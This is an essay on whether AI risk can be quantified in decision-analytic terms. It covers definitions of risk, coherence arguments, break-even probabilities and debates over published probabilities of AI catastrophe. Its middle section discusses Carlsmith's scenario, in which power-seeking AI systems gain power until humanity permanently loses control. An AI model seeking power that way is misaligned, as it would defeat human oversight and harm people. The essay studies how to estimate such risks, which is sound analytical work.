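# Can AI risk be assessed as decision analysis defines risk, and what do people mean by the word?

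## What "risk" means in decision analysis and in other uses

In everyday English, risk is the possibility that something bad will happen. The word has a narrower meaning in decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when you don't know how your choices will turn out. People usually use "AI risk" to mean the harms that artificial intelligence might cause, from a chatbot giving wrong medical advice to humans losing control of very capable systems and dying out. Researchers, companies, lawmakers and the public do not all mean the same thing by the term.

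Someone who says "the risk from AI is serious" may mean that AI could cause a terrible event, without having a view on how likely that is. Someone else may mean that AI systems are dangerous things to have around, as petrol is. A forecaster may mean that the probability of a disaster is high, or at least higher than most people think. An insurer may mean that the average loss across all possible outcomes is large. All four could agree that the risk is serious and still disagree about most of what matters for deciding what to do.

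Risk analysts have also struggled to agree on what "risk" means. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that one of the first things the Society for Risk Analysis did was set up a committee to define the word. The committee worked for four years and then gave up, advising each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly. Official definitions exist today, including some in law, and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, collects three. The international standard ISO 31000 defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". The Society for Risk Analysis defines it as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences of an activity". The US Environmental Protection Agency refers to predicting the probability, nature and magnitude of adverse effects. Only the agency's definition mentions probability, and the ISO definition does not mention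 harm.

### Five senses of the word

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, distinguishes five common technical uses of "risk". The smoking examples below are Hansson's. The AI examples are Kasirzadeh's, except the one for a decision with known probabilities, which is invented.

| What "risk" stands for | Smoking | AI |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not happen | Lung cancer is one of the major risks for smokers | Power-seeking AI systems pose a major existential risk |
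| The cause of such an event | Smoking is the most important health risk in industrialised countries | Insufficient testing of generative models is a significant risk |
| The probability of such an event | The risk that smoking shortens a smoker's life is as high as 50% | The risk that a language model answers a query wrongly is about 5% |
| The expected loss, which is probability times size of harm | The total risk from smoking is higher than from any other cause that risk analysts have examined | A 1% chance of wrong medical advice, at $500,000 a claim, is a risk of $5,000 per consultation |
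| A decision with known probabilities | Whether to smoke, since the odds of the diseases are so well known | Whether to keep a spam filter whose makers know its error rate from millions of messages |

"Risk" can refer to an event or a cause, which can be described without numbers, or to a quantity, either probability or expected loss. Engineers mostly use the word for one of these two quantities. Everyday speakers have hardly adopted the technical definitions.

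People discussing AI often shift from using "risk" to mean a cause of harm to using it to mean the probability of harm. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is a hazard, or risk source, meaning something that can cause harm, regardless of how likely it is to do so. It is correct English to call the model a risk in the causal sense, but a listener can't infer from this how many people would use it for an attack or how often the defences would hold.

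In the table's medical example, Kasirzadeh multiplies the chance of wrong advice by the average cost of a medical liability claim to get $5,000. Even if that chance is accurate, the result is right only when every piece of wrong advice ends in a claim. A patient may ignore the advice, or a doctor may catch it. If one wrong answer in a hundred led to a claim, the expected cost would be $50. Risk analysts call the whole course of events from the hazard to the loss a scenario, and the calculation should use the scenario's probability.

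Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is much more recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on accidents in nuclear power plants. According to the NRC, this was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that breaks an accident into steps, gives each a probability and combines the probabilities. Expected loss has since become the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other.

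The study defined risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences, and used car accidents as an example. The United States had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and one in 300 killed someone, so the risk to society was about 50,000 deaths a year. Averaged over 200 million people, that is a one in 4,000 chance of death per person per year.

The same chapter of the study gives a good reason not to rely on this formula alone. Under the formula, an accident that kills one person every year is as large a risk as an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. The NRC observed that society generally views the single large accident less favourably than the many small ones.

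### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

Six years later, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition that keeps likelihood and consequences separate instead of multiplying them. They argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it happened.

An answer to all three is a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole set of them:

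R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The scenarios must not overlap, so that no event is counted twice. A scenario's consequence may have several parts, such as deaths and lost property. The severity of the harm is the size of the consequence on a stated scale, such as the number of deaths.

In a hypothetical example, an operator plans to let an AI system run part of a city's infrastructure for a year, and an analyst lists three scenarios.

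| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths | Chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 90% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Small accident | 9% | 10 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Large accident | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The fourth column adds up to an expected loss of 10.9 deaths, though no year would have that result. There is a 90% chance that nobody dies, and nearly all of the 10.9 comes from a scenario with a 1% chance. The last column gives the probability of at least a given number of deaths, which the average leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick calculate it by adding up the probabilities from the bottom of the list, and they call a plot of the result a risk curve. Here the curve passes through a 10% chance of at least 10 deaths and a 1% chance of at least 1,000.

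A certain loss of 10.9 deaths a year, or 109 over ten years, also gives 10.9 when probability is multiplied by consequence. But with the certain loss, people die every year and a thousand never die at once. A city facing it would look for ways to reduce the steady toll, while a city facing the uncertain loss would want to know how the large accident starts and whether its hospitals could cope.

This is why Kaplan and Garrick call the formula "probability times consequence" misleading and say "probability *and* consequence" instead. In their view, a single number holds too little information to convey a risk. Kaplan later said the same of a curve, and held that only the full set of triplets is always enough. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes expected value as a simple but insufficient definition, because it doesn't suit anyone who gives the extremes more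 weight than the average.

Any list of scenarios is incomplete, and critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* objected that it could leave out accidents no one had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category called "other" to the table, with its own probability. They argue that there is always some evidence about this probability, because nothing in the category has happened so far. If it had, the analyst would have listed it by name. The analyst can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to estimate the probability from the years without such an accident.

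The quiet years are stronger evidence about the years to come the more closely the two resemble each other. They are decent evidence for a type of reactor that changes slowly, but much weaker evidence for AI systems whose abilities change from one year to the next, and there the "other" line may make up a good part of the total.

On this definition, a risk includes the chance that a hazard causes damage, so it is not a property of an object in the way that weight is. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard to everyone, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They express this as a rough equation, risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, and add that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. More formally, a hazard is the set of triplets with the probabilities removed.

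Risk also depends on what a person knows. A hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it. In a case from Los Angeles, some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching for his mail carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky.

So risk depends on what one does and what one knows, and the phrase "the risk of this AI model" is incomplete because it specifies neither. The same model has one set of triplets on a machine with no network connection and another when it can run commands inside a bank. Two assessors may both reason well and still assign different probabilities because only one has read the test results.

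### Risk as part of a choice

Ronald Howard, a professor at Stanford, coined the term "decision analysis" in 1966. The *Handbook of Decision Analysis* gives both his definition of the field and that of Howard Raiffa of Harvard, who wrote the first book on it in 1968. For Raiffa, decision analysis prescribes how a person choosing under uncertainty should find the course of action that fits their own "basic judgments and preferences". Howard's *An Assessment of Decision Analysis* (1980) describes the procedure as representing the decision-maker's information and preferences.

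A decision therefore has three parts: the options, the information about where each may lead, and the preferences among the results. Analysts often draw them as a tree that starts with the options, branches at each uncertain event, and ends with the results.

A set of triplets describes one option on such a tree. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that the question "what is the acceptable risk?" cannot be answered by considering risk alone. A rational person accepts a risk only for the sake of something that comes with it. The acceptable risk is whichever one comes with the best option after weighing costs and benefits, and a smaller risk attached to a worse option is unacceptable.

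Suppose that, in the invented case, a safeguard would prevent the large accident and change nothing else. The expected loss would fall from 10.9 deaths to 0.9. Whether to buy the safeguard would still depend on its price, what else the money could buy, and how heavily the operator weighs a rare disaster against frequent small losses. The option of keeping AI out of the infrastructure also needs its own table, because systems that people run have accidents too.

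Paté-Cornell asks analysts to keep preferences out of risk estimates. Preferences enter only when someone decides what to do, through a utility function, which is a scale of how good or bad each outcome is for that person. In this theory, a rational decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected utility. An operator who thinks 1,000 deaths at once are more than a hundred times as bad as 10 can include that in the utility function without changing the 1% probability. In public argument, people often mix estimates with preferences, and those who dread an outcome more tend to state a higher chance of it.

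The foreword to the second edition of the *Handbook of Decision Analysis* (Parnell, Bresnick and colleagues, 2025) explains the value of information as what it would be worth to learn today whether an event will occur tomorrow. Suppose the operator does not know whether the chance of the large accident is 0.1% or 1.9%, and finds the two equally believable. The average is still 1%, and the expected loss is still 10.9 deaths. Suppose too that the operator would buy the safeguard if it saved at least five lives on average. On present knowledge it saves ten on average, so the operator buys it. If a test indicated that the chance was 0.1%, the expected saving would fall to one life, and the operator would not buy the safeguard. The test is worth paying for because it could change this choice, and a test that could not would be worth nothing to this decision, however much people learned about AI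 from it.

People also don't need to agree on every probability to agree on a decision. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, describes a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The board had put off a safer design for 11 months. Phillips built a decision tree with the managing director and the staff, and it favoured the new design. Several directors objected to particular probabilities or financial values, so the managers tested the objections in the model. The old product came out ahead only when three changes were made together, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting. The case suggests checking how far a number would have to move to change the decision before arguing about the number, though it does not prove that this will resolve every dispute over probabilities.

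### Frequencies, degrees of belief and Knight's distinction

The 1% in the invented table can be a frequency probability or a subjective probability. As a frequency probability, it is the share of similar cases in which the large accident happens, and the cases that count as similar are called the reference class. As a subjective probability, it is a person's degree of belief that the accident will happen, expressed as a number that obeys the rules of probability.

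Kaplan and Garrick think that the two schools, which have argued for some two centuries, are both right and are talking about different things. They give the degree of belief a definite meaning by imagining a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone about to draw a coupon blindfolded has a certain confidence that its number will be 632 or lower, and they call that confidence 0.632. A person who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is exactly as confident that the horse will win as that the coupon's number will be 632 or lower, although the race will happen only once.

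An analyst can also combine the two readings. For Kaplan, likelihood is a frequency when an event repeats and a degree of confidence when there is a single attempt, such as a mission to Mars. Often a frequency exists in principle but nobody has measured it. The analyst can then distribute degrees of belief over its possible values, as the operator did with 0.1% and 1.9%. Kaplan finds this format the most useful, and the fuller version of the triplet definition replaces each single probability with such a distribution.

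Kaplan and Garrick deny that treating probability as a degree of belief makes the whole assessment a matter of taste. They follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with exactly the same background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. Many who read probability as degree of belief require only that each person's probabilities be consistent with each other, and allow two well-informed people to start from different ones. With plenty of evidence this disagreement matters little, because updating by Bayes' theorem brings the two people's probabilities closer together. When evidence is scarce, the starting probabilities can determine most of the answer.

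The economist Frank Knight instead used "risk" for cases where the probabilities are measurable and "uncertainty" for cases where they are not. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, Knight (1921) wrote that a measurable uncertainty is so different from an unmeasurable one that it "is not in effect an uncertainty at ..." (quoted in Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*). He wanted to explain profit. A business that knows the odds of its losses can treat them as a fixed cost over many ventures, so lasting profit must come from uncertainty that cannot be measured.

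Decision theorists adopted the distinction. They call a decision one "under risk" when the probabilities are known, and one "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known. This is the last of the five senses in the table, and it fits poorly with the others because the better people know the odds, the more properly their situation is called a "risk". By that standard, "the risk from AI is serious" would imply that someone knows the probabilities, and few who say it mean that.

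Hansson doubts that decisions with known probabilities occur much outside textbooks. We know probabilities for certain only with things like dice and coins, which we suppose to be perfectly fair. Nearly every real choice is a decision under uncertainty, and treating it as a decision under risk is often a useful simplification. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the failure rates that engineers infer from long, well-documented use of a component from the rates that experts expect of a new type of component, which need constant revision. Any estimate of the probability that some future AI system will cause a disaster is, at best, like the estimate for the new component.

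Kaplan and Garrick would reply that probability is meant for cases with insufficient data, where, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." A follower of Knight can accept that a person can give a number for almost anything. The remaining dispute is whether that number should be treated like a well-measured frequency.

Hansson argues that even when experts give an exact probability, an outsider has to add the chance that the experts are mistaken, and that this chance may be the larger part of the danger. Suppose experts put the probability of an accident at one in a million. An outsider thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that their analysis is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the probability of an accident is one in a hundred. The outsider's overall probability is then about 11 in a million, of which 10 in a million come from the possibility of expert error.

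## The case for giving AI risk a probability

The strongest case for treating AI risk as a risk in the decision-analytic sense starts from the choices people face, not from evidence about AI. Governments and companies have to decide how much testing to pay for, which models to release and how soon. Doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. Anyone who makes these choices consistently already acts as if AI disasters had probabilities, even if they never write them down, and writing them down lets other people check them.

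### How choices reveal probabilities

In *Truth and probability*, the philosopher Ramsey (1931) proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by what the person is willing to do or stake because of it. One of Ramsey's examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is right but isn't sure. Suppose a wrong turn would waste an hour, and the traveller would walk at most 15 minutes out of the way to ask someone. If only time matters, the traveller is acting as if there were a 25% chance of being wrong, because a 25% chance of losing an hour is an average loss of 15 minutes. We can work out this probability without records of earlier travellers.

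The same calculation works for a company. If it would pay at most $1 million for a test that was sure to prevent a $100 million loss, it acts as if the loss had a 1% chance of happening.

Ramsey also set out axioms about choice that imply the laws of probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar result from betting in 1937, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. One of Savage's conditions is that a person can rank any two options, and that the rankings never form a circle. Another is the sure-thing principle. If a minister would fund a testing centre on learning that AI progress will be fast, and would also fund it on learning that progress will be slow, the minister should fund it without knowing which. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if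 maximising expected utility, with a single set of subjective probabilities. The conditions don't require an event to have happened before, so they apply to a first AI catastrophe as much as to the next car accident.

Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability may accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, called a Dutch book. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and also 0.51 in its denial. This person would pay 51 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the person spends $1.02 to receive $1.

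Few people would make such an obvious mistake, but it is easy to make a similar one about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI accident costing more than $10 billion will happen in the next ten years. Such an accident would be bad, but bookmakers could still pay out. Asked separately about causes, the person gives a 2% chance that misuse will cause the first such accident and a 3% chance that malfunction will, and agrees that there are no other possible causes. For $10, a bookmaker sells the person a bet that pays $100 if any such accident happens. The bookmaker then buys two $100 bets from the person on the cause of the first accident, paying $2 for misuse and $3 for malfunction. The person has paid $10 and received $5, and any payouts cancel, so the person loses $5 whether or not an accident happens.

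| What happens | Person collects | Person pays out | Net result, including the $5 already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| First accident comes from misuse | $100 | $100 | −$5 |
| First accident comes from malfunction | $100 | $100 | −$5 |

De Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that betting prices that break the laws of probability always allow a Dutch book, and that prices that obey them never do, at least with a finite number of bets.

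One objection is that the person can refuse to bet. A bookmaker who would exploit them may never turn up, and if one took the opposite side of each bet by mistake, the person would be sure to win. Defenders of the argument answer that the loss is only a sign of inconsistency, because the person has valued the same thing at $10 under one description and at $5 under another, whether or not anyone exploits it.

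Governments can't refuse to bet as easily as gamblers can, because waiting is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation to the one before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when engineers warned NASA without large statistical trials to draw on. Like Kaplan and Garrick, the paper argues that analysts have to work with probabilities even when they have little evidence, and adds that these probabilities often have to come from experts' qualitative judgments.

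Consistency does not make a probability accurate. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance and its absence 99.99% is coherent, and so is someone who says 90% and 10%. In the accident example, the person could restore coherence by lowering 10% to 5% or by raising the other two figures, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either change. Ramsey distinguished this "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic, which concerns how well beliefs fit the world. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that no reference class is informative about losing control of superintelligent AI. The coherence argument doesn't depend on a reference class, but it also doesn't provide the evidence that a good one would.

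Savage's condition that people can rank any two options is also open to doubt. Many people would not know whether to bet on an AI catastrophe by 2050 or on drawing a number below 30, blindfolded, from 1,000 numbered coupons, if both bets offered the same prize. They may not have an exact probability that a choice could reveal. A single real choice also usually reveals only a limit on the probability. A government that pays for a safety measure has acted as if the danger were likely enough to justify the price, but a probability of 1% or 40% could be enough.

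### When a rough number settles the choice

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong, and draws on decision theory to claim that rational people must model uncertainty with probabilities. Almost everything is a risk by that definition, so someone deciding what to do needs to know whether the probability is high enough to matter, but often doesn't need a more precise estimate.

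Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a loss of 1,000 units. If the chance is *p*, the measure saves 500*p* units on average, so it is worth buying when 500*p* is more than 1, which means when *p* is above 0.2%. This is the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (share of the chance it removes × size of the loss)

A forecaster who puts the chance at 0.4% expects the measure to save 2 units, and one who puts it at 3% expects it to save 15. Both should buy it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than seven. A third forecaster, who puts the chance at 0.01%, expects it to save 0.05 units and should not buy it. The first two don't need to resolve their disagreement before making this decision, but either could usefully argue with the third.

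The agreement depends on how well the measure works as much as on the forecasts. If the measure removed only 5% of the chance of disaster instead of half, the break-even probability would rise to 2%, and the forecasters at 0.4% and 3% would disagree about whether it was worth taking. They would also disagree if the measure had only a one in four chance of working and halved the chance of disaster when it did. It would then remove an eighth of the chance on average, and the break-even probability would be 0.8%. For many proposed AI policies, people know as little about how well the policy would work as about how likely the disaster is, so the calculation should include both uncertainties.

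The cost also has to include any benefits the measure prevents. Delaying a model, for example, might delay a medicine it would have helped find. If the 1,000 units measure utility rather than money, people who dread a catastrophe more will have a lower break-even probability.

### Breaking the question into steps

Few people can say where a single probability of AI catastrophe came from, and splitting it into steps makes it easier to examine. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written when Carlsmith was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It considers one kind of scenario, in which AI systems with badly chosen or badly learned objectives gain power over people because it helps them achieve those objectives. It divides this scenario into six steps that must all happen by 2070, and the probability of each step assumes that all the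 earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
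| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He put the chance that the fourth step doesn't happen at 35%, mainly because smaller accidents would probably give warning first, and because companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid such a damaging mistake. He put the chance that the fifth happens at only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of humanity permanently losing control.

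Critics can dispute these reasons individually. A reader who accepts every estimate except the one for the fifth step, and puts that at 4%, gets a total of about 0.5%. That is a tenth of the original estimate, but the disagreement is now about whether people could contain AI systems that had already done great damage. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used a related method in *Conditional Trees*. From interviews with 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters, they produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk.

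In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without breaking the new figure down into steps. The original numbers for the first two steps are probably the most outdated, since companies now build and sell AI systems that make and carry out plans. Treating both steps as certain and leaving the other four numbers unchanged gives 9.9%. Even in 2021, Carlsmith called the numbers unstable. Using low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations were in mind.

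Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The usual mistake is to judge each step separately, without considering whether the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, and each has an 80% chance if it is hard to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but a 20% chance if it is easy. An analyst who thinks the two cases equally likely will judge that each step, taken alone, has a 50% chance, and multiplying 50% four times gives 6.25%. The correct figure is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is 20.6%. It is higher because each step that happens makes the hard case more likely, so the second step has a 68% chance, the third 76% and the fourth 79%.

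Carlsmith warned of this danger, noting that people may find it difficult to imagine fully updating on the earlier steps. An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster would complete the fourth step, but it might also lead governments to ban some kinds of AI system, which would lower the probability of the fifth.

The same problem arises with safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) starts from the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in a thousand. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a hidden flaw that defeats all three, they fail together at least 5% of the time. Grossi (2025) likewise argues in *What are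 the odds?* that someone with no reason to favour one answer over another at each layer will at first underestimate the probability of doom, because the layers are connected.

A chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith noted that AI systems might seek power without meeting every condition on the list, which makes 5% a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two for this. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, use a fault tree, a diagram that can join events by "or" as well as by "and". In their tree, people might build a superintelligence directly or build a simpler AI that improves itself into one. An analyst can therefore raise the total probability by adding routes, or lower it by adding steps to a route. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote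 the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, as Carlsmith admitted, because someone who has already settled on the six numbers will tend to pick three that match.

### Uncertainty about the probability itself

For a single decision, one probability is enough, even for people who are very unsure about it, who often say that a single number would misrepresent them. That number is the average of the possible values, weighted by how believable each is.

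Someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is either 0.1% or 20%, depending on facts not yet known, and finds the two equally believable can combine them into a single probability by taking their mean, 10.05%. To see why, suppose there are two urns of 1,000 balls each, one with a single red ball and the other with 200. In each round, someone tosses a coin to choose an urn and then draws a ball from it. In 2,000 rounds, about 1,000 draws come from each urn, producing about 1 red ball from the first and 200 from the second. About 201 of the 2,000 draws are therefore red, or 10.05%.

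The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which for 0.1% and 20% is 1.4%. It is a good average for things that grow by multiplication, such as investments, but it gives the wrong chance of drawing a red ball. It also breaks the laws of probability. The chances of not drawing a red ball are 99.9% and 80%, and their geometric mean is 89.4%. The two means add up to only 90.8%, although one of the two outcomes is certain to happen. Some forecasters avoid this by averaging odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%, and the probabilities of the two outcomes then add up to 100%. But an insurer who relied on that 1.6% would charge $1.60 for every $100 of cover and pay out $10.05 on average.

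The choice of average can change a decision. If a measure costs 20 units and halves the chance of a 1,000-unit loss, it is worth buying when that chance is above 4%. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 20% is 10.05%, which is above the threshold, but their geometric mean is 1.4%, which is below it. The measure saves half a unit if the true chance is 0.1% and 100 units if it is 20%. The average saving is therefore about 50 units, well above the price.

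The mean is not enough for every purpose. If the person can first find out which urn is in use, the best plan is to buy the measure only for the second one. That plan gains 40 units on average after paying for the measure, compared with about 30 from buying it without knowing the urn, so the information is worth nearly 10 units. The mean also gives the wrong answer for repeated draws. Someone who draws ten times from the same unknown urn, putting the ball back each time, has a 45% chance of seeing red at least once. If each draw independently had the mean chance of 10.05%, the figure would be 65%. A company deciding whether to release one model can work from the mean, but a government planning for decades of similar releases needs to consider the two possibilities separately.

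### Testing the estimate of 1.6%

Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used uncertainty of this kind to argue that people worried about AI had overestimated the danger. Bates, a health economist by background, asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The questions assumed that someone had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and concerned a catastrophe caused by an AGI out of human control. For each question, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, was 1.6%.

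The same survey also gives much higher figures.

| Calculation from the same survey | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ask for one overall probability and combine the answers | 23.2% |
| Combine the answers to each step, then multiply the steps | 18.7% |
| Multiply randomly drawn answers and take the ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply randomly drawn answers and take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

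Bates borrowed the random drawing from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the universe would contain 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average would be 5 billion, but seeing no aliens would not be surprising, because there would be a 50% chance that none exist. The average number of civilisations is misleading when the question is how likely it is that there are any. In Bates's simulation each result is already the chance of a catastrophe, so the mean of the results is the overall chance, as it was with the urns.

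Bates's own results show that 1.6% is too low to use in a single decision. In about 5% of the simulated results, the chance of catastrophe is 50% or more. If the results are treated as possible states of the world, those cases alone make the overall probability at least 2.5%.

Forecasters have reasons to use the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's predictions of one event, and it has a good record for that purpose. But each simulated result joins answers from several people, so it is not anyone's opinion. The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few very low answers, and removing the most extreme answers to each question raises it to about 7%.

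Switching to the ordinary mean corrects only part of the problem, because the method still draws the answer for each step separately and so loses any connection between one respondent's answers. Suppose one respondent gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, with a mean of 25%. If respondents who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the rest, the 9.65% is also too low as an average of what they believe. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and left the correction to a better statistician.

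Bates's broader point, that we should spend much more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, is better supported than the 1.6% estimate. Roughly half of the simulated results were below 3%. The case for spending more follows from the value of information in the urn example, provided that differences between respondents are evidence about the world and not just about the respondents. Bates also did not treat 1.6% as negligible. A donor would think hard about giving bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried that chance of death, and Bates expected most measures that were good value before the essay to still be good value after it.

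### How firm a basis a number needs

Disagreement among experts makes even the ordinary mean hard to defend, because someone has to decide whose estimates to include and how much weight to give each. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model that uses Carlsmith's steps and estimates from reviewers of his report. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%. In a distribution fitted to their answers, about a tenth of experts would give an estimate above 17% and a twentieth above 27%. The model's makers show the whole distribution because they thought it would be hard to defend any expected utility as credible if it was based on a pooled figure from such different views. Barrett and Baum also advise against pooling when experts differ in their basic assumptions, because the pooled number hides the reason for the disagreement.

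Barrett and Baum wrote for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that applies risk and decision analysis to threats such as nuclear war and AI. In *Risk & Decision Analysis*, GCRI places itself between people who would quantify every risk and people who object to quantifying risks this uncertain. It is willing to give numbers, but only when it has "a sufficiently rigorous basis for doing so".

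This condition is compatible with the coherence argument because the two apply to different people. A minister who has to approve or block a project this week will act as if some probability were true. A research institute has no such deadline, and people may read its published number without the caveats, so it can reasonably withhold a figure that the minister would have to guess.

How rigorous an analysis needs to be depends on the decision. If a measure breaks even at a risk probability of 0.2%, and every seriously argued estimate is above 1%, a crude analysis is enough to justify buying it. The same analysis is not enough if the break-even probability is 5%, which is in the middle of the estimates.

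The range of estimates can serve this purpose without an average. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts with little evidence don't have to ask experts for probabilities. The brief, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die with three hidden sides. One visible side has a star and the other two are blank. If the die is fair, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. Someone offered a bet that is worth taking at any chance above 10% can accept it without guessing about the hidden sides. If the bet is worth taking only above 50%, the range isn't enough to decide, and the person has to judge how many of the hidden sides have stars.

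## The case that these probabilities are not usable risk estimates

Lohn's range works because everyone can see that the die has six sides and that only three are hidden. No similar facts limit the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on anyone's estimate of that probability.

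They limit this claim to extinction and to public policy. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and think companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful. They also largely agree that assigning a probability to a one-off event is legitimate in principle. But they argue that the published probabilities of AI extinction lack any justification that should convince a sceptic.

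Those numbers have become more common since they wrote. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, put the chance of an AI takeover the following year at about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy).

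Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to defend such a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can point to similar past cases, derive the probability from a theory, or ask people to trust the forecaster's judgment.

### Past cases and theories

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, such as those in the same city. Using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. In politics it is harder to say which cases are similar. No country had left the euro by 2015, so forecasters had to compare a Greek exit with other kinds of events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for 20 years, points out that one could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting has worked well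 for political events.

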